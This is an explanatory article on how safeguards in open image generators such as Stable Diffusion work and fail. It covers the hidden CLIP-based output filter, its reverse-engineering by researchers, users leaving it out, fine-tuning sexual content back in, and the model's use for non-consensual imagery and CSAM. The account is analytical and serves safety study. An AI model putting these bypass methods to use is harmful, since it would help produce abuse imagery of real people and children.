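# Disabling safety filters and retraining open image generators

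## How open image generators work and where safeguards can sit

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released on August 22, 2022, is the best-known one that anyone can download. The CompVis research group at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it with computing power donated by Stability AI. Earlier generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney ran only on remote servers, so the companies behind them controlled what users got back. Stable Diffusion could run on a user's own computer, where the user could leave out its safety filter and train it further on any pictures they had.

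People have disabled safety filters and retrained open image generators, often for harmless reasons and sometimes to make sexual images of real people who had not consented (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). How far a developer can prevent this depends on how the model turns text into an image and who controls each step.

### From a prompt to a picture

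Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). "Diffusion" refers to the training method, in which developers add random noise to pictures and train a neural network to predict that noise. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time to produce a new picture.

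"Latent" means that the network does this on a compressed version of the picture, to reduce the computation needed. Most of the data in a digital image records detail too fine for anyone to notice, but a network that works on pixels has to process all of it. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the strongest pixel-based models often took the equivalent of hundreds of days on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs these networks.

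The model consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the model's documentation page, gives the sample prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", which can illustrate what each part does.

The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers left the encoder unchanged while they trained the rest of the model.

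The denoising network does most of the work. It starts with a grid of random numbers, 64 by 64 cells with four values in each. At every step it estimates how much of the grid is noise, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. CompVis used 50 such steps in its own evaluations. The prompt comes in through a mechanism known as cross-attention: the network compares each location in the grid with each piece of the prompt and takes more information from the pieces that fit best. One region can drift toward "horse" while another becomes Martian ground. During training, the network learns to make this quantity small:

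L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the noise the developers added, z_t is the noisy grid at step t, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, about 860 million numbers in Stable Diffusion 1. Those numbers store what the network has learned about how horses or faces look.

The last component is the autoencoder. Its decoder expands the finished grid, in a single pass, into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each. Its encoder does the reverse, and the developers used it to shrink the training pictures. The grid has 16,384 numbers and the full picture has 786,432, so the denoising network handles 48 times fewer numbers than it would if it worked on the full picture. This is largely why a home computer with a decent graphics card can run the model.

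The decoder outputs an ordinary image, so checking it for nudity requires a separate program that runs afterwards. Stable Diffusion 1 came with one, an output filter based on CLIP.

### What the holder of the weights can do

A model has open weights when anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and change them on their own computer. The developer doesn't have to publish anything else, such as the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish these models from closed ones. More people have access, users can customize the model more deeply, and they can run it locally. The developer cannot take the model back and by default cannot see what people do with it.

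A company that hosts its own model can monitor for abuse, limit requests, close accounts, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms and share the result, and the developer may never find out.

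*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) represents a generated image as x = M(p, z), where M is the model, p the prompt and z the starting noise. The user of a hosted service normally controls only p. Someone who holds the weights also chooses z and, more importantly, can replace M with a modified model M' before generating any images. Some companies also sell retraining of their closed models, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o, but their customers can choose only among the methods on offer.

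Changing a model is not suspect in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists benefits of open weights, including that users can keep sensitive data on their own devices and that groups that could never afford to train a leading model can study and adapt one. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a language model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic posts.

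### Fine-tuning, DreamBooth and LoRA

Training Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to CompVis, and cost about $600,000. Fine-tuning avoids nearly all of that by continuing to train the finished weights on a smaller set of new pictures. The model keeps what it has learned about light, anatomy and perspective, and only has to learn what is new. Hobbyists fine-tuned the model to draw better anime characters, and others adapted it to medical images.

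Personalization is fine-tuning that teaches the model one particular person or object from a few pictures. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *DreamBooth* how to do this with three to five casual snapshots. Their method pairs the snapshots with a caption made of a rare, nearly meaningless word and an ordinary noun such as "dog". The noun lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, such as how they sit and run and what they look like from behind, and the rare word comes to stand for this particular dog. A user can then put the rare word in a prompt to generate an image of the same dog somewhere new, such as in front of the Acropolis.

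Training on so few pictures can make the model start to lose its ability to draw other dogs, so that every dog it draws resembles the one in the snapshots, often in the same poses. Ruiz and colleagues dealt with this by first having the original model generate pictures of ordinary dogs, then mixing those into the training data.

The whole process took about five minutes on one A100, a data-center GPU. CompVis used 150,000 hours of computing time on the same type of GPU to train Stable Diffusion, about 1.8 million times as much. The 30 test subjects were things like backpacks, toys and pets, but the method also works on people and can use pictures they have posted publicly.

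Fine-tuning of this sort may alter every weight, which leaves the user with a complete second model as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had already found a way around that for language models. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

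W' = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The rank r is a small number chosen by the person training the adapter, and α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, simple enough for BA to represent even when r is small. Their experiments mostly supported this, with LoRA matching or beating full fine-tuning on most of the language tasks they tried.

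For example, a 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, B (768 by 8) and A (8 by 768), with 6,144 numbers each. The adapter holds 12,288 numbers in total, about 2% as many as the original matrix.

This reduces the memory needed for training, because the computer only has to track updates for the small matrices. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the requirement from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The saved file is also much smaller; their GPT-3 checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

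Programmers soon adapted the technique to Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face runs one of the main hosting sites for models, and its guide *LoRA Support in Diffusers* describes training adapters on consumer graphics cards. The guide's example adapter is 3 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Creţu and colleagues report that training usually takes under an hour on a small graphics card.

An adapter file that small is easy to post and collect. A user loads it alongside the base model, adjusts its strength, and can remove it by subtracting BA. The adapter is a correction to one particular W, so it can't generate images without the base model it was made for. The more people have that base model, the more reason there is to make adapters for it. Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face came to host adapters in large numbers.

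### Drawing together what the model saw apart

Image generators can combine concepts they learned from separate images, an ability called composition. A model can generate an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, which no photograph shows, because its training data included astronauts, horses and pictures of Mars. Composition complicates any attempt to control a model by choosing what its training data includes.

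Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested whether a diffusion model could combine features in ways it had not seen. They used simple pictures of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, and trained the model on only four of the eight combinations. It learned to draw the other four as well. The last was the small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two of the three features, and the model learned it rather suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by the way the chances of getting each feature right multiply. A picture is right only if its shape, colour and size are all right, so a model that gets each feature right half the time succeeds on about 13% of its attempts, and one that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds on about 73%.

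Image generators do not always combine concepts correctly. Trained on a less favourable set of four combinations, the same kind of model drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and fine-tuning did not fix the problem. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had trouble producing pandas in unusual colours and tinted the background or the lighting instead. CompVis warns that Stable Diffusion version 1 does poorly on requests like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere".

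A newer experiment gives a better idea of when composition works. For *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on geometric shapes, varying the share of possible combinations that appeared in training. With 75% of the colour and shape pairs in the training set, the models got all the remaining pairs right. Even with 25%, they got the shape right 93% of the time and the colour 95%. Training on more kinds of pairing helped, but adding more pictures of the same pairings did not consistently improve results.

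The models did badly at combining shape with number at every level of coverage. At 75% coverage they scored 10% on shape and 46% on count, though most of those pictures showed touching objects, which the scoring software merges into one. The models also did much worse with values outside the range they had seen. After training on pictures of two to seven objects, they were right only about half the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

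These are toy settings, and neither group claims that its numbers carry over to a model trained on billions of photographs. Safety work still has to plan for the general pattern, which is that models can often combine familiar things in new ways but mostly cannot produce unfamiliar ones. Deleting every known example of CSAM from the training data may therefore not be enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them. Creţu and colleagues report that child-safety organizations such as Thorn therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

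### Four places for a safeguard

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) groups safeguards by stage of a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Developers of image generators can put safeguards in four places, which differ in who can undo them.

**Training data.** Only the developer can remove unwanted pictures before training, so that the model never learns from them. Users cannot undo this, but anyone with the weights can add the missing pictures later through fine-tuning. Users of a hosted service can do so only if the company sells fine-tuning.

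**Weights.** A developer can also edit the model after training so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, which is called concept erasure. The edit is part of the downloaded weights, so users don't have to install anything. But anyone who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning or by loading an adapter. And if the developer published the unedited version earlier, anyone who kept a copy can still use it.

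**Output filter.** The filter is a separate program, so whoever runs the model controls it. On a hosted service, that is the company, and users have no access to the filter. Someone running the model on a home computer can choose not to run the filter, which requires no training images or retraining and leaves the model unchanged.

Stable Diffusion 1 was released under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, one of a family of "responsible AI" licences that attach conditions to use. The model card lists impersonating people without their consent as misuse. A user can ignore a licence without any technical work, and a developer who wants to enforce it first has to learn of the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine.

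Hosting sites have more direct power, since they decide which models and adapters to publish and can take them down. Removing a model stops new downloads from the site but does not affect copies that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can share those copies through peer-to-peer networks regardless of the developer's wishes. Someone then has to find the copies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as something researchers still need to build.

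## The output filter shipped with Stable Diffusion 1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages. On August 10, 2022, it announced a version for researchers, who could apply for access to the weights. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put the number of researchers at just over a thousand and noted that the model lacked the filters OpenAI had built around DALL-E 2. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were also using the model to make 1.7 million images a day, but did not mention a safety filter.

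The public release followed twelve days later, on August 22. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traced the filter's history in the public code and found that the developers had added it only three days before the release. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that the model had leaked outside the research programme before the public release and that users of the forum 4chan were making nude images with it.

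### What Stability AI asked of users

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as a "Safety Classifier included by default" that removes images the user may not want. Users could "readily" adjust its settings, and the company invited suggestions for improving it. On this description, the filter resembles a search engine's safe-search setting. It offers little protection to someone whose face a user puts into a sexual image, because that user wants the image.

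Stability AI relied mainly on the licence and users' goodwill to protect other people. It told users that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and hoped that everyone would use it "in an ethical, moral, and legal manner".

The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), gives anyone a permanent, free and irrevocable right to copy, change and share the model, and it expressly allows fine-tuning. It also forbids eleven uses. Among other things, users may not break the law with the model, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, or spread false information to hurt someone. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The list does not specifically mention sexual images of adults, so a sexual image of a real person would breach the licence as harassment or as a violation of local law.

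No clause of the licence mentions the filter, so running the model without it was not in itself a breach, whatever the user went on to make. The licensors reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, but they had no technical means of doing either to a file on someone's own computer.

The remaining way to enforce the licence was in court. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence, points out that lawyers cost money and that a licensor can recover only what the offender has. A successful lawsuit might produce little more than a promise to stop, backed by a judge's order. The critique acknowledges that terms can be worth having even if they do not always work, because some people read and follow them.

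Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* was somewhat firmer about the filter than the licence was. It states that the model is intended to be used with the filter. It also warns that the training dataset, LAION-5B, contained adult material and was unfit for use in products without further safety measures.

### How the filter judges a picture

The filter relies on CLIP, the OpenAI model whose text encoder also processes Stable Diffusion's prompts. CLIP has a second encoder for pictures. Each encoder turns its input into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and OpenAI trained the two together so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. For example, the embedding of a nude photograph is close to that of the word "nude".

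This allowed the developers to build a filter without training a new network for it. They chose 17 words and short phrases, ran each through the text encoder, and stored the resulting embeddings in the filter. They did not publish the words. When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, the filter computes the picture's embedding u and compares it with each stored embedding c_i by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

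cos(u, c_i) = (u · c_i) / (‖u‖ ‖c_i‖)

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The developers set a threshold for each stored concept by hand, between 0.18 and 0.22. CLIP rarely scores a picture and a text far above 0.3 even when they match well, so these thresholds are not as low as they look. If the picture scores above the threshold for any of the 17 concepts, the program shows a black image instead.

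The filter also has three "special care" concepts. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* shows from the code that when an image resembles one of them, the filter becomes stricter, lowering all 17 ordinary thresholds by 0.01. The resemblance alone does not block the image.

As an invented example, suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 768, and that a picture's embedding was (2, 3, 6) and a stored concept's was (6, 3, −2). Multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results gives 12 + 9 − 12 = 9. Each embedding has a length of 7, because the squares of its numbers add up to 49, so the similarity is 9/(7 × 7), or about 0.184. If the threshold for this concept is 0.19, and the picture also stays under the other 16 thresholds, the user sees the picture.

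Now suppose the same picture also scores 0.21 against a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.20. The ordinary threshold falls from 0.19 to 0.18, so the score of 0.184 is now too high and the user gets a black image. A reduction of 0.01 only matters for pictures that were already close to the limit.

### What the filter missed and what it blocked by mistake

Rando and colleagues wanted to know which 17 concepts the developers had chosen. Although nobody can read a word directly from its embedding, anyone can run a guess through the same encoder and check whether the numbers match, as attackers do with scrambled passwords. The researchers tried common English words and published lists of offensive ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two, using about a minute of computing on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar. They later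 learned that LAION, the organization behind the training dataset, had already put a plain list of the concepts online without explaining its purpose, and the list confirmed their results.

All 17 concepts referred to sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts represented children. Because no concept covered violence, the filter let violence and gore through in the researchers' tests, even when the pictures depicted children. The special-care step only lowered the thresholds for sexual content, so it could not block these pictures. The filter also did not check whether a picture showed a real person.

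Even for sexual content, which the filter did cover, the wording of a prompt alone could get images past it.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none of the blocked pictures they show was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had placed pictures of Trump close to the abbreviation "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), one of the filter's 17 concepts. The researchers saw a risk of bias, because such accidental associations can make a filter treat some people's pictures more harshly than others'.

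Fifteen attempts at one prompt cannot show how often the filter went wrong in general, and Rando and colleagues did not try to measure that. Others ran into the same problem. Boykis got a black image when trying to make a picture of dolphins for a blog post. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) rejects the built-in filter for counting inappropriate images in its experiments because the filter raised too many false alarms, but describes it as good enough for warning users.

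Lowering the filter's thresholds would have blocked more nudity but also more harmless images, such as pictures of dolphins, and raising them would have let more of both through. Reducing both kinds of error required a classifier that could better distinguish explicit images from harmless ones, and covering violence required adding new concepts to the filter.

### Why the developers hid the list

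The developers gave two different reasons for keeping the concepts secret. Hugging Face staff added the model card's first description of the filter on August 30, eight days after the public release, and explained the secrecy as a way to make reverse-engineering less likely. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software, the developers told them that the aim was to limit users' exposure to explicit content and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

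Rando and colleagues granted that sparing users a list of explicit words was a reasonable aim, but thought the disadvantages of hiding it were greater. People were already building applications on Stable Diffusion, and its users ranged from children to professional artists. An application developer who did not know that the filter ignored violence had no reason to add a second filter for it. Users also could not tell whether the hidden list included things that someone merely wanted to censor.

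The researchers drew on a long-standing principle in computer security, that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. They recommended that developers document their safeguards, keep a public record of known weaknesses, and name someone to whom outsiders can report new ones. Their own results weaken the case for secrecy as a defence, since about a minute of computing was enough to overcome it. Secrecy had also kept information about the filter from application developers who wanted to use it properly.

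### A step the user could leave out

Better documentation and a more accurate classifier would have helped developers who wanted a filter, but they would not have stopped anyone running the model at home from leaving it out.

Some of the early software for Stable Diffusion came without the filter, so its users had nothing to switch off. Boykis describes two ways of running the model in late 2022. People could use Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library, which applied the filter, or they could download the model and run it on a sufficiently powerful home computer. Boykis writes that the downloaded version had no filter.

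A little arithmetic shows why a better classifier could not have solved this. Let r be the share of forbidden pictures that the filter recognizes when it runs, and let s be the share of forbidden pictures that come from people who run the model without it. Of all the forbidden pictures that people make, the filter then blocks

r(1 − s)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s is 80%. A filter that recognizes half of the forbidden pictures it checks blocks 10% of all forbidden pictures. Even a perfect filter blocks only 20%, because it never checks the other 80%.

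Nobody has measured s for Stable Diffusion, but it was probably high for the most harmful pictures, because people trying to make them had the strongest reason to avoid the filter. False alarms may have raised it further, because users whose pictures of dolphins kept being replaced with black squares also had a reason to disable the filter, and once it was off, it no longer blocked anything else they made.

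An optional filter is sensible if its purpose is to spare users unwanted pictures, as Stability AI's release post suggests. But letting users turn it off is a serious weakness when the filter has to protect other people, and the licence was the only other safeguard on a downloaded copy. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that the licence, the user agreement, the beta testing and the filter together posed no substantial barrier to making NCII. They add that Stability AI did not publicly report any tests of how easily people could use the model to make it.

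### DALL-E 2 kept its filters on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, four months before Stable Diffusion's release, and ran it only on its own servers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes filters that rejected prompts and image uploads if they appeared to break the company's content policy, which banned adult, violent and political images. Automated systems and human reviewers also monitored use. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI checked generated images for sexual content too, required users to register, and suspended accounts over suspicious activity.

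The check on finished images did the same job as Stable Diffusion's filter, except that users could not skip it. They could still try to fool the filters, but only on a service where the company could see the attempts and close their accounts.

OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually and used the time to adjust its safeguards. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on May 18 that early users had made more than 3 million images, a total that Stable Diffusion's beta testers would later match in two days. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed violations in about 30% of those cases and deactivated the accounts. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The figure excludes violations that the systems failed to flag, and OpenAI had chosen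 these users partly because it trusted them.

OpenAI kept tightening the rules during the preview. At first it only asked users not to share realistic pictures with faces in them. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that the service later began rejecting uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and that OpenAI made its content filters more accurate. The service ran on OpenAI's servers, so each change applied to every user immediately. Stability AI could also publish a better filter, but it would affect only people who installed it and kept it running.

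OpenAI has kept this arrangement. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, which documents a much later system, describes checks on the request before generation, on any pictures the user supplies, and on the finished image before the user sees it.

Server-side filters are also imperfect. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers later got some sexual content out of DALL-E 2. But they found no evidence that anyone had successfully used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for doing so.

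The location of the filters does not fully explain this difference, because OpenAI had also changed what the model learned. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and removed them from the training data before training DALL-E 2. Because OpenAI set the classifiers to miss as few of these pictures as possible, most of the pictures they removed did not break the content policy. The filtering removed about 5% of the dataset.

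OpenAI accepted that loss because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned. The filtering also skewed output toward men, which the company first noticed in images from test models. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on filtered data produced almost only men, while one trained on unfiltered data produced more women. A comparison of captions confirmed the bias. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often. OpenAI compensated by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer.

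Someone who got past every filter on OpenAI's servers would still have been using a model trained on few explicit images. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on many, and removing its filter let users generate everything the model could produce. Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter.

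## Stable Diffusion 2: filtered training data and the users who stayed with version 1.5

On November 24, 2022, three months after the first public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI published version 2.0, whose developers had removed most sexual images from the training data. Someone running a model at home can leave out an output filter, but doing so does not give the model knowledge it never acquired. They can still train the model further or keep using an older one. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which Runway had published in October.

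### What a threshold of 0.1 means

Both major versions drew their training images from LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the images with a LAION classifier built on CLIP embeddings. Its score, p_unsafe, estimates the probability that an image is explicit. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers discarded images that scored 0.1 or higher, a threshold the card describes as conservative.

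Stability AI trained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2 from scratch on the filtered data. Continuing from the version 1 weights would have taken less computation, but those weights had already been trained on explicit images.

A threshold this low removes many harmless pictures, and most of them show people. A beach photo resembles a nude more than a mountain photo does, so it tends to score higher. Suppose a collection of 10,000 pictures contains 300 explicit ones, 3,000 ordinary pictures of people and 6,700 pictures of other things. If the filter removes 297 of the explicit pictures, 1,200 of the ordinary pictures of people and 67 of the rest, the developers lose 1,564 pictures, 81% of them harmless. Only three explicit pictures remain, but the share of pictures showing people drops from 33% to 21%.

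Those proportions are made up. LAION (2024) found that removing everything above 0.45 eliminated about 3% of the dataset, or 176 million images. LAION chose that threshold by looking at samples, and judged that it removed most of the explicit material. The developers of version 2.0 also discarded everything between 0.1 and 0.45.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) confirmed that the filter had "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. The new dataset also made the model much better at architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes.

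OpenAI had accepted a similar loss with DALL-E 2, but its customers had no unfiltered version to go back to.

### Mostaque's reason for the filter

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, explained the decision to users on the chat service Discord. *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), an article in The Verge, quotes him as writing "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", so the developers had to remove one or the other.

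His argument is that a model can combine concepts it learned separately. A company that runs a model on its own servers can let it learn both concepts and then try to block the combination, but the developer of an open model cannot, so one of the two has to be left out of the training data.

The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports two replies from Mostaque to critics. He said that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included both, and that anyone who wanted sexual content could put it back by fine-tuning. He compared the model to a pizza base, to which people could add whatever toppings they liked.

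These replies conflict. A person who fine-tunes version 2.0 on pornography gets a model that has learned about both children and sex, which is what Mostaque wanted to avoid. He also said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. OpenAI had reasoned the same way about DALL-E 2, but only OpenAI could retrain that model, while anyone could retrain Stable Diffusion.

The filter still made some difference. Stability AI had given every user of version 1 a model already trained on both. With version 2.0, someone first had to collect pictures and retrain the model, and others could skip that work only if that person shared the result.

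### The complaints

Some users were angry on the day of the release. The Verge's article quotes one who said that Stability AI had "nerfed" the model, gamers' slang for deliberately weakening something. Another called the removal of sexual content censorship and thought the end user should decide. Others were calmer, pointing out that people could easily add nude pictures back and that the update did not affect earlier versions. One of them said users could already generate naked celebrities. Some users praised the release, including one who found 2.0 better at interpreting prompts and producing coherent photographic images.

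Some users were angry about a change unrelated to the filter. They had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy and game artist, to prompts to get more impressive pictures. This stopped working in version 2.0, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. Mostaque denied this and said the cause was a new text encoder. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on a dataset that it never published and that apparently contained the names of a great many artists and celebrities. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data, where those names were much rarer.

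Stability AI may have welcomed the result. Mostaque did not answer when The Verge asked whether the changes were meant to head off lawsuits. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) considered it reasonable to assume that they were.

The new encoder also made it harder to generate photorealistic celebrities, which may have given famous people a little protection against sexual deepfakes. It did not protect people such as classmates or former partners, who were probably never in the encoder's vocabulary, because people who want to depict them use personalization.

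Because the text encoder and the filter changed at the same time, it is hard to say how many users rejected version 2.0 over the loss of sexual content. Some missed being able to prompt for particular artists' styles, and everyone had to learn to write prompts differently. Users also could not carry over adapters and fine-tuned models made for version 1, because version 2.0 had entirely new weights.

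### Unstable Diffusion

One group of critics, an online community called Unstable Diffusion that made sexual images with AI, started a Kickstarter campaign in December 2022 to fund its own model. Game World Observer reported that the organizers wanted to reject the "limiting rules" of AI companies and planned to train the model on 75 million images. According to CBR, they also promised better human anatomy and raised $56,177 from 867 backers. That is less than a tenth of what it cost to train Stable Diffusion 1, though fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch.

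The cartoonist Sarah Andersen accused Kickstarter of enabling theft from artists and of funding a tool that could make non-consensual pornography. Kickstarter suspended the campaign before the end of the month, and Kotaku Australia reported that all the backers got refunds. At the same time, Kickstarter issued a statement, *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, which did not name Unstable Diffusion. The company said it would consider whether a project used artists' work without their consent and whether it put anyone at risk of harm.

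Kickstarter's suspension cut off this source of money but did not affect the models people already had. Hobbyists who wanted a more explicit model could fine-tune version 1.5 without raising any money.

### Version 2.1 relaxes the threshold

After 13 days, on December 7, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter. It said it had listened to users and wanted to reduce false positives. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the new threshold as 0.98.

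With the threshold at 0.98 instead of 0.1, the filter removed only pictures that were almost certainly explicit, rather than keeping only those that were almost certainly harmless. In the example above, suppose the new threshold removes 210 of the 300 explicit pictures and only 15 ordinary pictures of people. The developers keep almost everything they wanted, but 90 explicit pictures remain instead of three.

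The developers fine-tuned version 2.0 on the larger selection of pictures instead of starting again from scratch. For the smaller of the two main models, this took about 16% as many steps as the original training. Mostaque had also recommended fine-tuning to users who wanted sexual content back. Stability AI reported that people and anatomy improved.

Stability AI said the relaxed filter "still stripped out adult content". It would have caught the overwhelming majority of the known abuse images in LAION's dataset, which LAION later found scored above 0.99. But Mostaque had justified the filter by the danger of combining children with adult sexual content, and the relaxed version let adult pictures scoring between 0.1 and 0.98 back into the training data, some of them presumably explicit.

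Both versions could still produce some sexual images. According to the model card for 2.0, filtering "partially" mitigates the problem. A year later, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had made harmful content much harder to create. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, found that versions other than 1.5 could still produce some explicit images, but that 1.5 was the most problematic.

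### How version 1.5 came out

Version 1.5, which Runway published on Hugging Face in October 2022, continued the training of the earlier version 1 models. *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a public thread that the Hugging Face employee julien-c opened, records that Stability AI asked for the model's removal and called it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, since a Runway researcher had helped to create Stable Diffusion, the model was under an open licence, and Stability AI had donated computing power. Stability AI's lawyers soon withdrew the request.

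It is unclear whether concern about sexual images played any part in this, although people in the thread suspected it did. A month before version 2.0 came out, one commenter argued that the "genie" had been out of the bottle since version 1.4, which Stability AI itself had released in August. The commenter predicted that fewer people would upgrade if the company restricted later versions.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) still called Stable Diffusion 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" and attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more heavily filtered versions. Version 1.5 was by then more than a year old, and better successors existed for most other purposes.

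Child sexual abuse offenders also preferred version 1.5. In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford group and the child-safety organization Thorn, documented that people were using open image models to produce CSAM. A later Thorn case study of version 1.5, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, found that it remained the most popular base model among these offenders. They mostly used derivatives further trained on adult pornography. Some also made LoRA adapters from existing abuse images to generate new images of the same victims.

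In a sample of communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, Thorn found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared as of June 2023. A later update put the share at around 1%. The proportion of sampled AI images that looked photorealistic rose more clearly, from about 66% in the original analysis to 82.8% in the update. Even at around 1% of shared files, photorealistic AI images can seriously hinder investigators looking for children in danger, who first have to work out which images show a real child.

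### The search of LAION-5B

Until late 2023, researchers had mostly assumed that composition alone explained how image models could produce CSAM. Thiel's December report showed that LAION-5B also contained actual abuse images. According to Fortune (2023), the work began in September with a tip from another researcher, who had noticed suspicious keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset.

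Billions of pictures are too many to check by hand, and possessing CSAM is illegal, so Thiel's team combined several automated methods and did not view the abuse images.

Most of the work relied on hashes, short codes computed from an image file. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so researchers can check for a match without seeing the picture. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so it finds only exact copies. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

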